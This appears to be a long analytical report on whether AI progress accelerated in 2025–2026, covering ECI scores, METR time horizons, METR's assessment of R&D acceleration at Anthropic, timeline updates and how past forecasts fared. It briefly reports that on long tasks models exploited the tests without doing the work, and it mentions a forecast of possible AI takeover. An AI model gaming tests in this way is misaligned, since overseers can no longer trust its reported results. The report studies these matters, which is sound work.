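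Whether Opus 4.5, which was celebrated that winter, marked faster or slower progress than the trend depends on which set of tasks is used. It came out three and a half months after GPT-5. On the old tasks, its time horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, which implies a doubling about every 100 days. On the new tasks, it was 1.5 times as long, which implies a doubling every six months.

Opus 4.6 was a bigger step on this measure. METR first gave it a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following chance results too closely. The correction, which METR logged on 3 March 2026, cut the figure to about 12 hours, according to Metavert. The difference is equal to about five weeks of progress at the usual rate of growth. Even at 12 hours, the horizon had more than tripled in the six months since GPT-5, doubling about every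 103 days. This is a little faster than the trend since 2023 and just outside the interval around it, but the comparison leaves out the large uncertainty in each model's own horizon.

AI models exploiting the tests instead of doing the tasks also became a bigger problem as horizons approached 16 hours, above which METR considers its tasks unreliable. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes for this reason. The 50% and 80% horizons are therefore both somewhat overestimated for the strongest models. METR also found that the two horizons had grown at very similar rates, so the apparent lag of Opus 4.6 at 80% was probably not the start of a lasting split between them.

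METR's longer tasks from November 2026 should make time horizon measurements above 16 hours more useful. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists METR among the organisations that tested Fable 5.2 before its release but gives no time horizon for the model.

### Did users see a jump in one kind of work?

A general index can hide a jump in one domain. Suppose agent tasks make up a quarter of an index, and over six months models improve by 12 points on those tasks and 3 on everything else. A simple average would rise by about 5 points, which would look unremarkable, while people who use agents all day would see four times as much progress as everyone else. The ECI has the same weakness, though it is not a simple average. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model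 can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

METR's data allow a rough check for coding. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The record score rose by 6.2 points between GPT-5 and 5 February 2026, so horizons should have doubled about 1.2 times, but they doubled nearly 1.8 times. Coding agents therefore seem to have improved somewhat faster than models in general that winter. However, the extra half a doubling is much smaller than METR's margin of error for a single model, and Epoch AI offered the conversion only as an approximation.

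*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a statistical model to split the general index another way, into four abilities: scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, "fluid intelligence" and older question-and-answer tests. By the summer of 2026, AI had passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge, but was only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic work. That would help to explain why agents suddenly mattered to users so long after chatbots had become good at exams. The result is not very secure, because four of the statistical model's ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently, and Zhu's analysis of twelve benchmarks found no separate group for agent tasks.

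A single ability can improve much faster than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it must do without writing out its reasoning, which is a different measure from METR's. Before GPT-6 Astra, the researchers' median forecast was that this horizon might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although it did so well on the tests that the estimate is imprecise. This was several years of expected progress at once, in an ability that most users would never think to check.

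The capability data show fast growth before and after December 2025, with no clear break in the trend. Coding agents can still become suddenly more useful without a jump in capability. Wiblin's explanation is that handing over a job had become quicker than doing it, and steady gains in reliability could produce that change on their own.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview above trend?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the general public, revived the argument about acceleration. Wiblin counted it as ahead of the trend when he shortened his forecast that July. The claim is hard to check because Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic instead calculated its own version of the ECI, using both internal and public benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Outsiders can't recalculate that score because some of the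 benchmarks are private. The method can place a model on the common scale using any selection of tests, but a model will score higher if it is unusually good at the selected tests.

Fable 5 offers indirect evidence about Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model of the same class as Mythos, and in June it was exactly on the trend from GPT-5. If Mythos Preview was already equally capable in April, it was two months ahead of the trend, or about 2.5 points. That would be a real lead, but smaller than the margin of error on Fable 5's score, which is about 3 points in each direction. If Anthropic improved the model between April and June, the lead was even smaller.

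METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Extending the trend from GPT-5 at one doubling every 129 days gives about 13 hours for early April, so Mythos Preview looks ahead of the trend. Extending it from Opus 4.6 instead gives nearly 17 hours, which makes the result look ordinary. The true figure could be well above 16 hours, but METR's tasks at the time could not measure a horizon that long. On the public evidence, Mythos Preview may have been slightly ahead of the trend, but the data do not support the stronger claim that it started a faster one.

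### How little three months can establish

Suppose progress can be either steady, at 15 ECI points a year, or fast, at 30. A forecaster initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is fast. After three months, she measures a gain of 6 points, which is closer to the 7.5 expected from fast progress than to the 3.75 expected from steady progress. How much should she change her estimate of that chance?

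Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 0.25 to 1:

new odds = old odds × e^{[(g − s)² − (g − f)²] / 2σ²}

Here g is the measured gain, s is the gain expected if progress is steady, f is the gain expected if it is fast, and σ is the typical error in the measured gain, assumed to be 2 points. For three months the multiplier is 1.42, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.36 and her belief in fast progress from 20% to about 26%.

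If the same pace continues for a year, the gain will be 24 points. The predicted gains at the two speeds are 15 and 30 points, which are much further apart, while the error is still 2 points. The multiplier is therefore 277, and her belief rises to about 99%.

| Measured gain | Belief that progress is fast |
|---|---|
| 3.75 points in three months | 4% |
| 6 points in three months | 26% |
| 7.5 points in three months | 59% |
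| 24 points in a year | 99% |

Even a quarter exactly as good as fast progress predicts should leave her only a little more convinced than not.

The example is simplified. Real progress can happen at any speed and can change speed during the year, and the starting belief of 20% is arbitrary. The error of 2 points is roughly right for recent records, but if each of the two scores had an independent error of that size, the error in the gain would be 2.8 points, and the two results would be 23% and 81%. A record is also the highest of many scores, so it tends to include some luck. And the record moves only when a company releases something, so the gain over any three months depends heavily on the release dates.

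In Epoch AI's list, the rate of progress depends heavily on the period measured. Between June and October 2025, the record score rose at a rate of about 9 points a year, and many people concluded that AI was slowing down. From 7 October to 11 December, it rose at 27 points a year. It rose at nearly the same rate from early February to late April 2026, then gained only 0.8 points by early August. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, a period that covers most of these swings, the average was 15 points a year.

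## What does evidence from inside the AI companies add?

Outsiders can test a model only once a company releases it, and by then the company may have been using something better for months. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, adds that the companies run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, so they also get more out of the same model. Two sets of internal evidence came out in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and several well-known forecasters moved their dates to 2027. Figures from OpenAI and Google suggested that AI could reliably finish only real research tasks that take a person minutes.

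### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff polls, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

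METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's chart shows the rate rising from about 15 points a year to about 29.

That interval describes the statistical uncertainty in a single index. METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. Members of METR's team disagreed with one another about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

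### One step or a steeper line?

In the spring, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, had used public data to try to answer the same question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on the ECI, but on Anthropic's index it looked more like six months of progress in just over two.

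A single strong model can't show whether progress has sped up. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year, and then one model scores well above that trend. The company may have found a one-off improvement, after which scores will again rise by 15 points a year, or its scores may now be rising by 29 points a year. Over the next six months, scores would rise by about 7.5 points in the first case and about 14.5 in the second. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

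METR also looked at three unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores continued along the steeper line. Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of 1.7 times in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

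The difference between the estimated speedups of 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. The new models matter more because they extend the record. If Mythos had been a one-off jump, the estimated speedup should have shrunk as months of ordinary progress followed, but it grew slightly.

### How firm is the estimate?

METR's estimate depends on how it analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any speedup to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

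The comparison also depends on the company's normal rate of progress, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points would be a speedup of only 1.45 times.

Much of Anthropic's public acceleration also came from catching up with the frontier, according to Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Catching up explains less of the progress after June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the record on the public ECI.

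The index could also mislead in the other direction. METR noted signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and a full-year average would partly hide such a rise.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup, though Anthropic removed the specific evidence for this from the public version. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but can't explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

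METR's estimate, which it called a guess, was that perhaps 80% of the speedup in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.24 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its high figure of 3.

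Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, but leave open how much AI contributed. This conflicts with METR's view less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only training compute, while companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. An economist could count the money spent on running agents as an input, while METR counts the agents' work as help from AI.

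Forecasters need to know which explanation is closer to the truth. If most of the speedup came from ordinary spending, it should fade once budgets stop growing so fast. But if most of it came from AI, progress could keep getting faster, because each better model helps build the next one sooner.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and were estimating their own speed rather than the company's.

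Even if the figure of 12 is correct, the overall speedup could be only about two. Suppose half the time spent developing a model goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the experiments, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

There is also good reason to doubt the 12. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overrate AI's help, such as those from its 2025 trial with programmers.

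Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more. METR found no obstacle that looked likely to halt progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, so the redactions are no reason to think Anthropic changed them. But outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, and METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

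Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

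Anthropic had already been unclear about a threshold of its own. The company plans to have made its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

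In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public statement in August would not have known how close the company was to that threshold.

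### Forecasts move to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on forecasts for the "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, all six authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

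Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". If METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

This result was very unlikely under the group's own forecasting model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several other ways to estimate a date.

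| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
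| Keep only runs of the group's old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Most start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or what staff say about their own productivity. If Anthropic's speedup is smaller than METR estimates, several of the dates would move later.

The method in the last row also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more, and thinks METR would be eight times as likely to report a doubling if the speedup were that large as if it were smaller. After such a report, her odds rise from about 0.04 to about 0.33, which is a 25% chance. The group was right not to rely on this method alone, because a model that gives 4% to something that then seems to happen may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but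 reached no firm conclusion.

Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), gave three days of lectures that month and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi reports that Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He was describing a risk on the current path, not giving a median date.

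Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten but had two complaints about how people had shortened theirs. First, they could have known most of this already. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Yet Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

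This is a fair criticism of anyone who had believed the companies' figures, since going from 1.7 to 1.9 should not move a forecast by three years. But AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate how well their products work. Someone who had discounted their claims learned much more from METR, an outside group that examined the internal data without payment from Anthropic and reached much the same answer.

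The other complaint was that some people then went too far and treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. Zvi himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR's range somewhat supports his caution. At a speedup of 1.3 times, AI's share would be about 1.24, which is within what Greenblatt had already expected.

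### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often AI succeeded at its researchers' real tasks, broken down by task length. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI updated its figures in November with a revised method and a longer series. Naam used them to argue that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

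He found that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. To estimate the benchmark equivalent, he took METR's 80% horizon and applied the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. This gave horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the real figures. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

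Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for failures that the model did not cause, such as when researchers gave it an ambiguous or impossible task or its tools broke. He says different assumptions about this allowance would not change his overall conclusions much.

Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by their own experts' time, adjusting for the full tenfold difference would cut the gaps to factors of about three and four. METR had itself pointed out this difference, and Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* also warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. The rule of thumb adds some uncertainty too, because it extends beyond anything METR had measured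 when METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. But four hours is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so there is a gap even without the rule.

If real horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones, even a 33-fold gap would mean only a delay, of about 20 months (roughly five doublings at four months each). Naam's more important claim is that real horizons are growing more slowly. Between June and October, OpenAI's real horizon at 80% grew much more slowly than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap was widening. Five months of data from one company is a weak guide, for the same reasons as three months of ECI scores, and OpenAI changed its method during that period. But if the slower growth continues, the forecasts for 2027 will be badly wrong.

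### How both findings can be true

METR measured how fast AI scores are rising on tests with clear goals and checkable answers. OpenAI and Google measured how often AI succeeds at whatever their researchers ask for. Test scores can rise rapidly even if the success rate on researchers' requests is low or rising more slowly.

An 80% success standard is especially hard to meet when some requests are unclear. For example, a model might complete half of all four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks when the instructions are good. If 15% of requests in a real office fail whatever the model does, it must complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the kind of curve that METR fits, it can do that only for tasks of up to 15 minutes. If 20% of requests were certain to fail, it could not reach 80% for tasks of any length.

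Hopeless requests can hide growth in the same way. Suppose the model then improves enough to complete half of all eight-hour tasks, but its users become more ambitious and the share of hopeless requests rises from 15% to 17%. Its horizon on the clear tasks doubles, but its 80% horizon on real work rises only from 15 minutes to 18. Naam's allowance for bad requests is meant to remove this effect, so his result depends on that allowance being right to within a couple of percentage points each month. His figures therefore support the claim that real work is harder than benchmarks much more strongly than they support any exact rate of improvement on real work.

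AI can also speed up research long before it is reliable. Suppose a researcher gives an AI a one-hour job that takes ten minutes to explain and check, and the AI gets it right half the time. When it fails, she does the job herself. Her average time falls from 60 minutes to 40, so she works 1.5 times as fast, even though the AI's success rate is far below the 80% standard. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly helped researchers and seldom replaced them.

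The forecasts for 2027 require more than this, because a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose its own questions and cope with vague goals, with nobody to redo its failures. METR's estimate is good evidence about how quickly AI is improving at well-specified work, and the OpenAI and Google figures are better evidence about how far it still has to go on other work. But those figures come from different companies, and Anthropic had not published success rates by task length in the same detail. Naam called this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace.

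In late November, OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same as a way to monitor the pace of development, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If the other companies agree, outsiders could compare how fast the underlying models are improving without waiting for a release. However, a model can become much better at predicting text and still fail when a researcher gives it a vague request.

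## How accurate are near-term forecasts, and do they move too much?

It is too early to score the forecasts for 2027, but the outcomes of many shorter-term forecasts are known. In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters greatly underestimated AI's future test scores. Respondents to a survey about 2025 predicted several test scores closely but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. These records also give some evidence on whether forecasters overreact to each release.

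### Early forecasts were far too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

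Forecasters in a contest predicted that AI would score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both of which the forecasters had thought very unlikely. The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%, and Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% even by 2025, a level AI passed three years before then.

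Unlucky timing made the MATH forecast look worse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast fell due. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the MATH score for 2026. It gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

The following year, the Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, where accuracy reached 69.6%, but were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had warned at the time that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked wrong, because he estimated that combining two existing methods could reach 74.2%. His own forecasts were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th (the 50th is his median). Metaculus did about as well. Two results are limited evidence, and Steinhardt was scoring his own forecasts,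 but he had published them and his reasons in advance.

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
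| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Individually, the experts' forecasts are not terrible, because events with a 25% chance happen often. The four outcomes were closely related, since better language models helped with all of them, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about language models than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the experts' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

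Superforecasters and experts underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. Both groups expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions that had come due, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate, the two groups were about equally accurate.

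### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
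| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

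On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, especially for FrontierMath, where the best score rose twentyfold. Some respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low because they did not extend the existing trend, and others' were too low because they thought companies would hide good hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required one model to solve more problems than all of them had together.

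Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained it, very close to the intended 80%. But the 684 ranges concern only five results, so a single surprise could have changed the figure a lot. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that models could give much help to people without expert knowledge. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Respondents also gave a 40% chance for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question could not be settled.

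These were not typical forecasters. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, taken naively, the benchmark results put such machines on track for that date. But a good one-year record is little help in deciding whose date for AGI to trust. Respondents with later dates scored slightly better on the benchmarks, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The tournament results also showed almost no relationship between accuracy on short questions and beliefs about disaster by 2100.

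### Half the revenue, three times the concern

The revenue forecast was the largest mistake in the survey, partly because the starting figure was too low. The $4.7 billion that AI Digest supplied used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By that December, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would give nearly $22 billion from the correct starting figure and remove a little under half of the error. The rest of the error came from actual growth of about 4.8 times, which hardly anyone expected.

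Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, finished third in the survey but also underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion. She notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she was too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that people in AI overestimate how useful it is.

Respondents also expected public concern to grow to about three times the level it actually reached. The measure was a poll asking people to name the country's most important problem, so it left out anyone who worries about AI but worries more about prices. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

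### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. It estimated that events overall had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation passed $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The group also judged that AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

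The 65% depends on how the group combined the predictions. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and the group did not want these to dominate. That is reasonable, but depending on the method, the same record could be described as anything from "two-thirds speed" to "slightly slow". Time horizons are even harder to grade. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

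In August 2026, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Events may have caught up somewhat with the scenario, but the group had also removed the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the scenario had been too fast. Among the remaining numerical predictions, the one for public concern was again the least accurate. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects under state control by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

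### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. Some other forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Naam later cited about four hours for the same model, which would exceed all three medians.

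A forecast about programming went wrong even faster. In late 2025, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, whereas earlier models had solved one each and three in total. It therefore reached the 2030 forecast only because it solved two problems that no earlier model had.

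Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have also looked too conservative. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. She had also listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance.

She scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models, and counted three of the easier tasks as done or probably done. AI had finished a Pokémon game, could probably make a cheap visual novel, and had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. None of the harder tasks was clearly done. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding, but it had made mathematical discoveries that might merit a paper in a top journal.

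Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concludes that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than its author had predicted. The number of tasks completed doesn't establish this on its own, because her probabilities already implied that AI would complete about four easy tasks and one hard one by December. Her stronger evidence is that AI completed several tasks months early. But she chose tasks that were easy to describe, and she admits that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

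### Would a trend line have done better?

In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

That result covers all 38 questions, and many of them suited simple rules because they asked about rare events that did not happen or about things that change slowly. Simple rules suit AI benchmarks less well. A forecast of no change for MATH in 2021 would have been 6.9%, even less accurate than the forecasters' 12.7%. There was also little trend to extend, since only a few models had been tested and all had scored poorly.

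A forecaster could still have looked at how fast AI had improved on other new tests. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* gives the example of LAMBADA, an older language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One such case is a good reason to consider a score of 50% on MATH possible, but not enough to predict it.

Extrapolating trends has worked well for measures with a long history. Cotra's median forecast for the top ECI score at the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly the sum of the existing record of 154 and a year's growth of 15.5 points. By late 2026, Globaia gave the record as 174, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI had changed its method.

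The panel's forecast for time horizons was well below the recent trend. At the recent rate of doubling every 129 days, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to nearly 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's original estimate for the whole period since 2019. The gap grows with time. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The 129-day trend reaches 8 hours in early 2027.

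Extending the recent trend would probably have beaten most forecasters on these questions, but it is easier to choose the right trend in hindsight. For example, after o3 raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% within weeks, anyone extending that rate would have expected a perfect score by the spring of 2025.

### Why effects in the world are harder to forecast

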